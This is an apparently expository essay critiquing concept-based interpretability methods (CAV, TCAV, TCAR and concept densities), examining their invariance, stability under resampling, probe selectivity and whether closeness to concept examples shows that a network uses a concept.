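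The gate multiplies a kernel sum over the desired examples by a kernel sum over the undesired examples, and compares the product for a new prompt with the products for a reference set of ordinary prompts. If the new prompt's product is lower than most of the reference products, the gate weakens the steering, and if it is lower than all of them, the gate switches the steering off. On the language model LLaMA3.1-8B, removing the gate worsened the loss on unrelated tasks. A simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest undesired examples, kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered model for all four steering methods tested, but lowered the combined measure of truthful and informative answers by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

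An unweighted version of the first gate would have flagged the zebra as far from the examples. With only tigers and lions as examples, the product of the two closenesses is 0.018 at the centre of either cluster but 0.000006 for the zebra. The steering experiments measured how well steered models answer questions, not whether an explanation was right. Still, a direction that worsens a model's answers when applied far from its examples is a poor basis for an explanation there.

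For a sample far from all the examples, it is therefore sensible to report the derivative with a warning that the examples do not cover the sample. The warning can be based on the two average closenesses used to compute the density, since both are practically zero there.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the values for head A, then head B. The first four rows use all four animals as examples, and their CAV before any scaling is the difference of means. The last row uses only tigers and lions.

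| Situation | Concept density | Linear sensitivity (A; B) | Density-gradient score (A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the tigers, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.227 | 0; 0 | 0.369; 0.369 |
| Near the zebras, (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.227 | 0; 0 | −0.369; 0.369 |
| Centre of the tigers, (1, 1) | 0.482 | 0; 0 | 0.036; 0.072 |
| Beyond the tigers, (1.5, 1.5) | 0.302 | 0; 0 | −0.299; −0.896 |
| Far from all examples, (4, 4) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1; 4 | −9 × 10⁻⁸; −7 × 10⁻⁷ |

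## How stable the scores are

In the square of four animals, replacing ten lions with cows among the negative examples reversed a CAV, although the network had not changed. Drawing new examples, slightly altering the photograph or choosing different units in the hidden layer can also change a concept score without changing the network's answers.

### One network, many coordinate systems

The scale of a hidden layer's activations is arbitrary. In a ReLU layer, tripling the weights and bias that feed one activation and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the output for every photograph unchanged. More generally, one can apply any invertible map τ to the representations if the head first undoes it. The feature extractor g becomes τ∘g, the head l becomes l∘τ⁻¹, and f does not change.

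Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that concept explanations should not change if τ is an isometry, a map such as a rotation or a shift that preserves all distances. They prove this for radial kernels, which depend only on distance, so that κ(h, h′) = χ(‖h − h′‖) for some function χ. For any example with representation hₙ,

$$\kappa\big(\tau(h),\tau(h_n)\big)=\chi\big(\|\tau(h)-\tau(h_n)\|\big)=\chi\big(\|h-h_n\|\big)=\kappa(h,h_n).$$

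Every term of the density keeps its value, so the density is unchanged. The region is also unchanged, because the support vector classifier's weights and constant depend only on kernel values.

Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the linear kernel in the prostate cancer example is not radial. In the layer described earlier, the positive examples average (3, 1), the negative ones average (1, 1), and the linear density is 2h₁. Moving the whole layer two units to the left changes the density at the average negative example from 2 to −2.

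Even a radial kernel does not protect the scores against stretching. The following example and the derivation after it come from the definitions, not from a paper. Suppose a photograph lies at (0, 0), a single positive example at (1, 0) and a single negative one at (0, 2). With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, the density is e⁻¹ − e⁻⁴ = 0.350. Tripling h₁ moves the positive example to (3, 0), and the density becomes e⁻⁹ − e⁻⁴ = −0.018. The head can compensate for the tripling, so the network behaves as before, but the photograph now counts as slightly unstriped. No kernel width would restore the sign, because the negative example is now closer to the photograph than the positive one.

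Dividing each activation by its standard deviation over a set of photographs would cancel such stretching, but not the effect of maps that mix activations. Measuring distance with the full covariance matrix could cancel that effect too, but 400 examples are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for a layer of 2,048 activations.

Sensitivity along a difference of means does not have this problem. Let d be the difference of means and A any invertible matrix, and replace h with Ah. The difference of means becomes Ad, and by the chain rule the gradient of the output becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ∇l. Their product is

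$$(Ad)^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}\nabla l = d^{\top}(A^{-1}A)^{\top}\nabla l = d\cdot\nabla l,$$

the same as before. A shift of the whole layer cancels out in the difference.

A classifier's normal w behaves differently. To keep the same boundary in the new coordinates, it has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, so the sensitivity becomes

$$w^{\top}A^{-1}(A^{-1})^{\top}\nabla l.$$

Suppose an invertible linear map A transforms the activations h, and the network and probe are adjusted so that they classify every photograph as before. The sensitivity w · ∇l stays the same for every w and every gradient only if A preserves distances. For example, w = (1, −1) and a gradient of (2, 1) give a sensitivity of 1. Tripling h₁ changes these vectors to (1/3, −1) and (2/3, 1), and the sensitivity to −0.78. If the head is linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. If the concept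 vector is instead a difference of means, (1, −1) becomes (3, −1) and the sensitivity is still 1.

Scaling the difference of means to length one loses part of this advantage. For each concept, it multiplies the sensitivities of all photographs by the same positive factor, which preserves their signs, but the factor differs between concepts. This is why concept sensitivity ranked two concepts in the wrong order in the example from Bai and colleagues. In that example, the activation h₀ was x₀/100 and the output was 10h₀ + h₁. If the positive and negative examples for x₀ differ by 1, the unscaled difference of means is (0.01, 0) and the sensitivity is 0.1, the correct value.

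### New draws of the same kind of example

A CAV depends on which photographs are in the example sets. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues show that the difference of means has covariance Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of their representations. Ten times as many examples in both sets therefore give a tenth of the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved the same 1/N rate for the difference of means and for logistic-regression probes when the positive set is fixed and the number of negative examples, N, grows. Schnoor and colleagues summarise these results in *α-TCAV*.

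Schnoor and colleagues also found that the TCAV score can remain unstable even when the CAV stabilizes, and they explain why with a simple model. Suppose that, for one photograph, the sensitivity varies between draws like a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. It is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ/σ = 0.1, this probability rises from 0.84 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 400, so the sign soon becomes reliable. For a neutral concept, μ is 0 and the probability is 0.5 for any number of examples. The sign, coded as 1 for positive and 0 otherwise, then has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

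A linear head gives every photograph the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score of a neutral concept switches between 0 and 1 from one draw to the next.

The usual remedy, Multi-TCAV, splits the examples into s batches, computes a CAV from each and averages the scores. This lowers the variance, but each CAV is noisier because it is computed from fewer examples. *α-TCAV* instead uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces the sign of each sensitivity S with a smooth value, Φ(αS). When α is large, this value is close to what the sign would give, and when α is near zero, it is about 0.5 for every example.

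Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings for α. The first is one divided by the standard error of S, which makes the smooth value equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if all true values were equally plausible beforehand. The second is the first divided by √(s − 1), which gives the same mean as Multi-TCAV with no more variance. To score a class, they estimate the covariance of the CAV once, use it to compute a standard error for each photograph, and average the smooth values.

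The table applies their formulas to one photograph, with five batches.

| Score | Value if S is half a standard error above zero | Variance for a neutral concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (TCAV) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Multi-TCAV | 0.60 on average | 0.05 |
| Smooth, matched to Multi-TCAV | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| Smooth, probability setting | 0.69 | 0.083 |

The variances in the last column do not fall as the number of examples grows. In the probability setting, a neutral concept is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, because α grows as fast as the sensitivity shrinks. Smoothing therefore reduces the instability but does not remove it. A fixed α would make the score converge to 0.5, but its effect would depend on the units of the sensitivity. Reporting the sensitivity with its standard error, which shrinks as examples are added, is more informative about whether a concept is neutral.

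Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs from CUB. They kept the representations of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, fitted a non-linear head to them, and scored ten attributes for ten species. They drew new examples 250 times for each budget of 40, 160 or 400. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N, while the variance of the class scores mostly fell more slowly. Plain TCAV varied the most, and the smooth score matched to Multi-TCAV varied the least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it matters more for judging one borderline concept than for finding the highest-ranked ones.

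The same kind of resampling affects a density only mildly. At a fixed h, the density is the difference between two averages of N kernel values, and with a Gaussian kernel each value lies between 0 and 1. The variance of each average is therefore at most 1/(4N), which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\rho(h)\le \frac{1}{2N}.$$

With 200 examples per set and a fixed kernel width, the standard deviation of a score is at most 0.05, regardless of the number of activations. The variation can still be large relative to a small density. If 5 per cent of the available positive photographs show striped shirts, a draw of 200 contains 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a new photograph of a striped shirt resembles only these, its density would typically vary between about 0.035 and 0.065 from draw to draw.

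The sign of a density can be as unstable as the sign of a sensitivity. Where the two averages are equal in expectation, the sign is close to a coin toss for any N, and membership of the region is similarly uncertain near its boundary. This affects the TCAR score less if the photographs of a class are spread out, because only those near the boundary move in or out of the region. If the whole class lay on the boundary, the score would jump like a TCAV score.

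Replacing one of 200 examples can change the density by at most 0.005. It can change a difference of means much more, because activations have no upper limit. A few mislabelled or very unusual photographs therefore distort a density less than a difference of means.

### A different choice of examples

Adding more photographs of the same kind does not help if the kind is badly chosen. Nicolson and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2020) and Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) for the finding that concept-based methods are sensitive to the example set. They add a case from melanoma classification, in which entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a CAV meant.

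A CAV can also encode position. If all the positive examples have their stripes on the left of the image, and the layer records position, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately trained CAVs for different positions to test whether a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears. For ordinary use, they recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts relate as expected, and visualising how each CAV depends on position.

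The bird experiments in *α-TCAV* separate the effect of how examples are chosen from the effect of random sampling. Schnoor and colleagues computed two reference directions for each attribute. The first is the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it, which may partly reflect the species in each set. The second compares birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averages over species. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two directions. The error of some smooth scores relative to the second direction rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because more examples gave a more precise estimate of the first direction.

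A density depends just as much on which kinds of examples it includes. In the square, leaving out the zebras and cows made a zebra's density slightly negative. With γ = 1, leaving them out raises a typical tiger's density from 0.482 to 0.982.

People can also exploit this freedom deliberately. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues manipulated the CAV of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards the sign they wanted. This shifted the distributions of the sensitivities, and with them the TCAV scores, without changing the network. The attack acts on the vector inside the hidden layer, so it does not show whether a believable set of negative photographs could produce the same vector. They present the attack as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to later work.

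Someone who controls a share of the negative examples can change a density by at most that share, but with control of all of them, they can make almost any photograph look unstriped by choosing negatives that resemble it. Publishing the example sets with the scores would let readers check for such manipulation.

### Altered photographs

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested how TCAR scores respond to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to mislead a network. For each image of a handwritten digit, they searched for the change that shifted the network's prediction most while altering no pixel by more than 0.1. Across all pairs of digit and concept, they then correlated the TCAR score with the true share of the digit's images that show the concept. The correlation was 0.99 with up to 20 per cent of the test images perturbed, 0.97 with half perturbed, and 0.90 with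 all perturbed.

In a second test, they cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto random scenes. The correlation was 0.82, close to its value on the original photographs. They conclude from both tests that the explanations are robust.

A correlation over classes is a lenient measure of stability. In the digit data, the true shares are all 0 or 1. If the perturbations lowered every TCAR score of 1 to 0.7 and raised every score of 0 to 0.3, the correlation would still be perfect, though 30 per cent of the images would have crossed the boundary of the concept region. The test also does not show how far the density of any single image moved. A stricter test would compare each image's density before and after the perturbation.

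The perturbations were also meant to change the network's predictions. Crabbé and van der Schaar report the correlation but not how many predictions changed. If many did, a score that hardly moved gave little information about why they changed. Similarly, if the density of "black wing" describes the bird, replacing the background should not change it. But if the network relied on the background, an explanation of its prediction should change.

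Stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A score that equals 0.5 for every photograph is stable but explains nothing. In the horse network, rotating the layer does not change the density of "blue background", and drawing a new set of similar examples hardly changes it, yet the head never uses the background.

Instability is more informative, because if two versions of a network give identical outputs but get different scores, the score depends on something other than the outputs. The sign change after tripling h₁ was an example, both for the density and for the classifier's normal. A sensitivity can also change too much in response to a tiny change in behaviour. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000h₁) to the head changes each output by at most 0.001 but changes the slope along h₁ by up to 1.

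### Symmetries of the network

Some networks have symmetries by design. A network that classifies heartbeats may give the same answer whether the beat comes early or late in the recording, and a network for molecules should ignore the order in which the atoms are listed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) tested whether explanations respect such symmetries. For CAVs and CARs, they measured what share of the concept classifiers' yes-or-no answers stayed the same when they transformed the input.

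Both methods gave fully invariant results only on invariant layers. In these layers, the transformation leaves the representation unchanged, so any function of the representation has the same value for the original heartbeat and the shifted one. In many earlier layers, the representation shifts along with the input.

An invented example shows what can go wrong there. Suppose a layer has three time positions and represents an early spike as (1, 0, 0) and a later one as (0, 1, 0). The head adds up the positions, so it outputs 1 for both. A person defines "spike" using the early spike as the only positive example and a flat recording, (0, 0, 0), as the only negative one. With γ = 1, the density is 0.632 for the early spike and −0.233 for the later one, so it misses the later spike. A linear probe with the rule h₁ > 0.5 misses it too. The sensitivity along the difference of means is 1 for both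 spikes, but the study tested concept classifiers, not sensitivities.

Shifting the positions preserves all distances, but the isometry proof does not apply here because only the new recording moves. In the proof, the photograph and the examples move together.

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose averaging an explanation over transformed copies of the input, which makes it exactly invariant once the average includes every transformation. On heartbeats and pictures of clothing, the results of both methods became steadily more invariant as the average included more copies, and CAR improved faster than CAV. In the example with three positions, averaging gives every spike a density of 0.056, which is invariant but far below the 0.632 that every spike would get in a layer that had already added up the positions.

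An invariant layer suits the density but can be a poor choice for a gradient-based score. Image networks often become invariant to shifts through average pooling near the end. The head after this pooling is often linear, in which case a logit's sensitivity to the pooled features is the same for every input and carries no local information.

A nearly invariant network can still have unstable gradients. In one image network, the predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, but the gradients with respect to the pixels lost the matching symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that an explanation method that is robust for an exactly invariant network may not be robust for an approximately invariant one.

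## Whether closeness to concept examples shows that the network uses the concept

Suppose a photograph of a zebra has a high density for stripes, and the value hardly changes when one draws new examples. To conclude that stripes mattered for the answer "zebra", one has to argue that the photograph's representation lies among those of striped examples, and that the region around those examples also picks out striped photographs not used to define it. One then has to infer that the layer encodes stripes, and from this that stripes mattered for the prediction.

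Crabbé and van der Schaar measure the density and the accuracy of the region, but these measurements don't establish that the layer encodes the concept or that the network uses it. A region may be accurate because of something that accompanies stripes, and the head may ignore stripes even if the layer encodes them. Crabbé and van der Schaar still claim that the network uses the concept. They want to understand how the representation allows the network to solve its task, and in an appendix they treat the density as a measure of a concept's relevance for a given prediction.

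Their definition of importance also leaves out concepts that matter because they are absent. In the square of four animals, head B outputs h₁h₂, which equals the stripes label. It outputs −1 for a lion because a lion has no stripes. Yet the lion's density is −0.482, so by their definition stripes are not important for the lion.

### What an accurate region has detected

The same problem arises with probes of language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input, given enough examples, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning.

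Their remedy is to also test the probe on a control task. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, using the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and used that category every time the word occurred. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its category. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

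| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

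The region for loops needs a similar control, because it may reflect only which digits carry the label. One would label every image of five randomly chosen digits as positive and all other images as negative, then check whether a region fitted to these labels is just as accurate.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's permutation test shuffles the labels of individual examples, so it does not provide this control. A classifier that only recognises digits would pass the test, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

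*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore bases its control labels on position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on those shuffled within positions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their scores were higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

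The digit concepts do not allow this second kind of test. Every 8 counts as having a loop, so shuffling labels among the 8s changes nothing. The test would require a concept that varies within a class, such as the crossbar some people put on a 7.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises random control tasks as too unlike language. In the control, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best model only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation. A probe that needs a lot of capacity or data then scores worse, without any tuning of its size.

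*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model itself instead of relying on a separate classifier, yet its method reached 74 per cent on the random categories. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe, since the representation may encode the information that the task requires. Similarly, high accuracy on random groups of digits would show that the layer encodes which digit an image shows, not that the region's kernel memorised its examples. The accuracy for loops would then give no evidence that the layer encodes anything more than the digit.

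Photographs raise a further problem because they show objects with their surroundings. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, to test how well a probe can detect an object without training on pictures of it. For horses, they trained a linear probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without, then collected other photographs without a horse that the probe wrongly classified as showing one. They trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from ordinary photographs without horses, so none of its training pictures showed a horse.

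They did the same for every object and tested both kinds of probe on new photographs with and without the object. The probes trained without the object were right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. Synthetic images that strongly activated the ordinary probes suggest that the car probe also responded to roads, and the horse probe to grass or hay.

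The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from such surroundings. But the procedure probably produces some of the similarity. The second probe's positive examples are photographs that scored highly on the first, so its vector will tend to be similar to the first whatever the first detects. This weakens the claim about what ordinary probes rely on. The warning about accuracy still holds, because a probe trained without any pictures of an object can detect it far better than chance.

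They list Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper among those that judge a concept classifier by its accuracy. Their own experiment used linear probes, but a kernel classifier is at least as flexible, so it could also learn to detect the meadow instead of the horse. A stricter test of a region would use negative examples from the same kinds of scene as the positive examples.

### A calculation without the head

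High selectivity would support the claim that the region corresponds to stripes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But even if the representation encodes stripes, the head may not use that information.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof that rotating the layer leaves their scores unchanged relies on the scores not depending on the head. They note that the explanations "exclusively rely on the concept density" and the associated classifier. They adjust the head to keep the network's outputs the same, but the proof never uses that adjustment. Rotating the layer without adjusting the head would make the network misclassify many photographs, but the scores would not change.

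Training with the head may make g keep what the head needs, but g can also keep properties that do not help with the task. Besides their experiment on tense, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on sentence pairs in which every main clause had a singular subject, so the subject's number could not help with the task. Probes then recovered the number from new sentences with 76 to 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 to 82 per cent for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. For the direct object's number, the ranges were 72 to 75 and 73 to 76 per cent. The probes could not have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in their test sentences did not occur in the sentences they were trained on. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that were random noise with respect to the task.

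These experiments show that networks encode properties they did not need in training, but not quite that the heads ignore those properties. A network trained only on singular subjects might still change its answer when the subject is plural, because nothing in its training discouraged this.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's bird network also started from pretrained weights, so it may still represent colours and patterns that it does not need to tell species apart.

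Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed gradient-based TCAV scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 classes of ResNet50, using photographs of dogs instead of photographs of each class. In their chosen layer, the scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. But in several late layers the scores for dog breeds did not stand out, although linear probes generally become more accurate with depth. They suspect that the vectors in those layers were poorly aligned with the concept. Whatever the cause, even if a probe easily detects dogs in a layer, the TCAV scores for "dog" in that layer may not be higher for dog breeds than for other classes.

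### Class scores compared with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar support their preference for TCAR over TCAV mainly by comparing both scores with human labels. They computed the scores at the last hidden layer for every class-concept pair, using the whole test set, and correlated each score with the true share of the class's samples that show the concept.

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
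|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR scores "more faithfully reflect the true association between classes and concepts". This is correct if the association is a fact about the data, but then TCAR has a built-in advantage because it is an estimate of the very share it is compared with. Suppose the region contains a fraction t of the samples that show the concept and a fraction f of those that do not. For a class with a true share of π,

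$$\text{TCAR} = t\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (t-f)\,\pi.$$

If t and f are the same for every class, this is a straight line in π, and the correlation is 1 whenever t is greater than f. Even a poor region with t = 0.7 and f = 0.4 would give a correlation of 1, and so would a separate classifier with no access to the network's activations. In the horse network, the TCAR score for "blue background" would equal the share of horse photographs with a blue background, even though the head ignores the background.

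TCAV estimates the share of samples for which a small step towards the concept raises the class probability, and this need not match the share that show the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an advantage of TCAR that its score, unlike TCAV's, reflects the rarity of fusion beats, one of the four kinds of abnormal heartbeat. But a fusion beat is abnormal however rare it is. If the network has learned this, a step towards "fusion beat" should usually raise the probability of "abnormal", and a high TCAV score would correctly indicate that the network uses the concept.

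This does not show that the TCAV scores were right. Some look odd, such as an association between American crows and yellow wings. The sensitivity of a class probability depends on the rival classes. If the only serious rival to "crow" is another black bird, a step towards yellow wings may favour either of them for no meaningful reason, but TCAV still counts the sign of the change. A CAV that points in the wrong direction could also produce an odd score.

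The comparison cannot show whether either score measures a network's use of a concept, because nobody knew which concepts the three networks used. Kim and colleagues' captioned photographs would make a better test, because their networks relied on the picture to recognise cabs. If a layer also encoded the caption, the caption concept could have a high TCAR score for cabs, although a measure of use should give it a low score.

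### The prostate cancer grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar present their medical example as evidence that a network can discover a scientific concept for itself. The data cover 171,942 men, and classifiers with a linear kernel could read the tumour grades from the last hidden layer with at least 90 per cent accuracy. But the grades follow from two of the network's inputs, the Gleason scores, by a fixed rule:

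| Grade | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | sum of 6 or less |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | sum of 8 |
| 5 | sum of 9 or more |

A hidden layer that merely preserved the two scores would already contain enough information to determine the grade. A flat boundary in the scores can separate grade 1 or grade 5 from the rest, since only the size of the sum matters. Grade 4 needs a non-linear step to be separated perfectly, because 4 + 4 lies exactly halfway between 3 + 4, which is grade 2, and 5 + 4, which is grade 5. But the network's first hidden layer has 400 units and might supply that step even with random weights. To show that the network learned the grades through training, one would have to fit the same classifiers to the raw inputs and to an untrained copy of the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar report neither comparison.

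They also found that the TCAR scores link higher grades with higher mortality, and they attribute this link to the network. But TCAR groups the patients by class. If the classes are the recorded outcomes, the pattern appears because men with higher grades die of the disease more often, and it would appear even if the head's predictions were random.

One can test directly whether the network uses the grade. The combinations 3 + 5, 4 + 4 and 5 + 3 all count as grade 4. If the Gleason scores affected the output only through the grade, otherwise identical patients with these three combinations would have the same predicted risk.

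### What a linear head can respond to

In the last hidden layer, where Crabbé and van der Schaar ran most of these tests, there is a more general reason to doubt that density shows use. Each logit there is usually a weighted sum, l_k(h) = u_k · h + b_k. Averaging it over the positive examples and subtracting its average over the negative ones gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n l_k(h_n^+)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n l_k(h_n^-)=u_k\cdot(m^+-m^-),$$

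where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average representations. In the square of four animals, the two averages coincide, so the difference is zero for any weights. The tiger logit h₁ + h₂, for example, is 2 for tigers, −2 for zebras and 0 for lions and cows. It averages 0 over the striped animals and 0 over the plain ones.

The tiger logit responds to tigers, but not to stripes as a property that tigers share with zebras. No other logit computed from this layer can respond to stripes in that way either, because a logit that was high for every striped animal and low for every plain one would separate the two groups with a flat boundary, which the square rules out. This is awkward for density-based scores because their advantage over linear probes is greatest when a concept is scattered over several clusters. In the last hidden layer, this is exactly when no single logit can respond to the concept as one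 variable.

The argument has limits. A linear probe can fail even where a flat boundary exists, as may have happened with the birds. The argument applies to only one logit at a time. After softmax, the probabilities of "tiger" and "zebra" add up to 0.79 at the centre of either striped cluster and to 0.21 at the centre of either plain one, so the outputs together distinguish striped animals from plain ones. For earlier layers, the head is not linear, so it may combine activations as head B does.

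A linear head also ignores many differences between activations that affect the density. The bird network computes 200 logits from its 2,048 activations, so the activations can vary in at least 1,848 independent directions without changing any logit, but a Gaussian kernel includes distance in all of these directions. Two photographs with identical outputs can therefore have different densities, and the examples nearest to a photograph may not be the ones with the most similar logits.

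The last hidden layer of the prostate network has 100 activations. The predicted probability of death depends only on the difference between the two output logits, which is a single weighted sum of those activations. The grades can therefore affect the prediction only by raising or lowering that sum, no matter how accurately five separate classifiers can identify them.

The equation above also shows a weakness of the gradient-based score. The right-hand side of the equation is the concept sensitivity along the unscaled difference of means. With a linear head, this sensitivity is the average difference in the logit between the positive and negative examples, so one can compute it from the logits alone. The sensitivity depends on the head, unlike the density, but if the positive examples of "stripes" are zebras and the negative examples are cows, it also includes whatever the mane contributes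 to the zebra logit.

### Reasons to expect use

A defender of density-based scores can still argue that training makes the network likely to use the concepts its layers encode. Late layers tend to keep information that is useful for the task, especially when they are small. The digit network's last hidden layer has only five activations, so it has little room for irrelevant information. But a high density for loops there may mean only that the network has recognised the digit, which its prediction already shows. The bird network's last hidden layer is much larger, so it has more room for concepts that the head does not need.

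Crabbé and van der Schaar's regions became more accurate with depth, which may also support the defender, since one might expect later layers to gradually lose a concept that the network had merely inherited. But the chosen concepts correspond to the classes, which deeper layers separate better, so accuracy would probably rise for arbitrary groups of classes too. A control task at each layer would show whether it rises faster for real concepts.

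Their closest evidence of use comes from a self-explaining network, a design that builds its explanation into the output. They trained one on handwritten digits, with the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{5}\theta_s(x)\,g_s(x).$$

Each g_s(x) is the activation of a concept that the network learned without human labels, and θ_s(x) is the weight it gives that concept for the image x. Crabbé and van der Schaar correlated these weights with the densities of the four human concepts over the test images:

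| Learned concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

They match learned concepts 2, 3 and 5 with vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops, and leave the other two unmatched. Unlike the human labels in the TCAR comparison, the weights directly affect the output. If the weights are held fixed, θ_s is also the slope of the output with respect to activation s, so the table compares a density with something close to a gradient.

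The result is still only indirect evidence that the network uses the concept. A correlation of 0.71 means that the density accounts for about half of the variance in the weight. The correlation of −0.69 for curvature repeats the same finding, because vertical line and curvature have opposite labels in these data. A weight that was larger for 1s, 4s and 7s would also correlate with the density of "vertical line", whether or not the network responded to lines. A learned concept adds the product θ_s g_s to the output, so a large weight has little effect when the activation is near zero.

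The density-gradient score would answer a more direct question here. With the weights held fixed, it is

$$D(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{5}\theta_s(x)\,\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial g_s},$$

where ρ is the density of vertical lines. It shows whether a small change in the activations that brought the image closer to the vertical-line examples would raise the output. The correlations leave this open, since a weight can be large on images near those examples even if the activation it multiplies does not change with vertical lines. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments on accuracy, class scores and maps do not include this score.

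## Testing use by changing the representation

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured densities and regions without changing the networks. One can test whether a head uses a concept by changing the head or the representation and recording the effect on the scores and the output.

### A head with random weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heat maps over the pixels in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers of Inception v3 and some smaller networks, starting at the output and working down. Maps of the plain gradient changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back to the pixels, stayed the same however much of the network was random. The Guided Backpropagation maps therefore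 could not have shown what the network had learned. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the signs of the attributions no longer correlated with the original ones.

They did not test concept scores, but the result for a random head follows from the definitions. In the horse network, the head is σ(6h₁ − 3), and a photograph of a horse against a blue sky lies at (1, 1). If random weights change the head to σ(−2h₁ + 5h₂ − 1), the output depends mainly on the sky. It is 0.88 for this photograph and 0.05 for a horse without a blue background. The sensitivity to "blue background" rises from 0 to 0.52, but the concept density stays at 0.43.

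The CAV does not change either, because Kim and colleagues fit it only to the chosen layer's activations. Only the head's gradient changes, which changes the sensitivity and the density-gradient score. A TCAR score can change only if one groups photographs by the network's predictions, because a random head regroups them.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that an explanation method should be rejected for a task if it ignores changes that matter to the task. This rules out the density as an explanation of what the head does, but not as a description of the layer. Randomising only the head leaves the density unchanged, but randomising the feature extractor changes it, so a density could pass a test that randomises the whole network.

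A change in a gradient-based score is much weaker evidence for that score. In the earlier brightness example, a classifier's normal gave a sensitivity of −0.71 to a concept that had no effect, and a random head would change that wrong value too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change may be noise.

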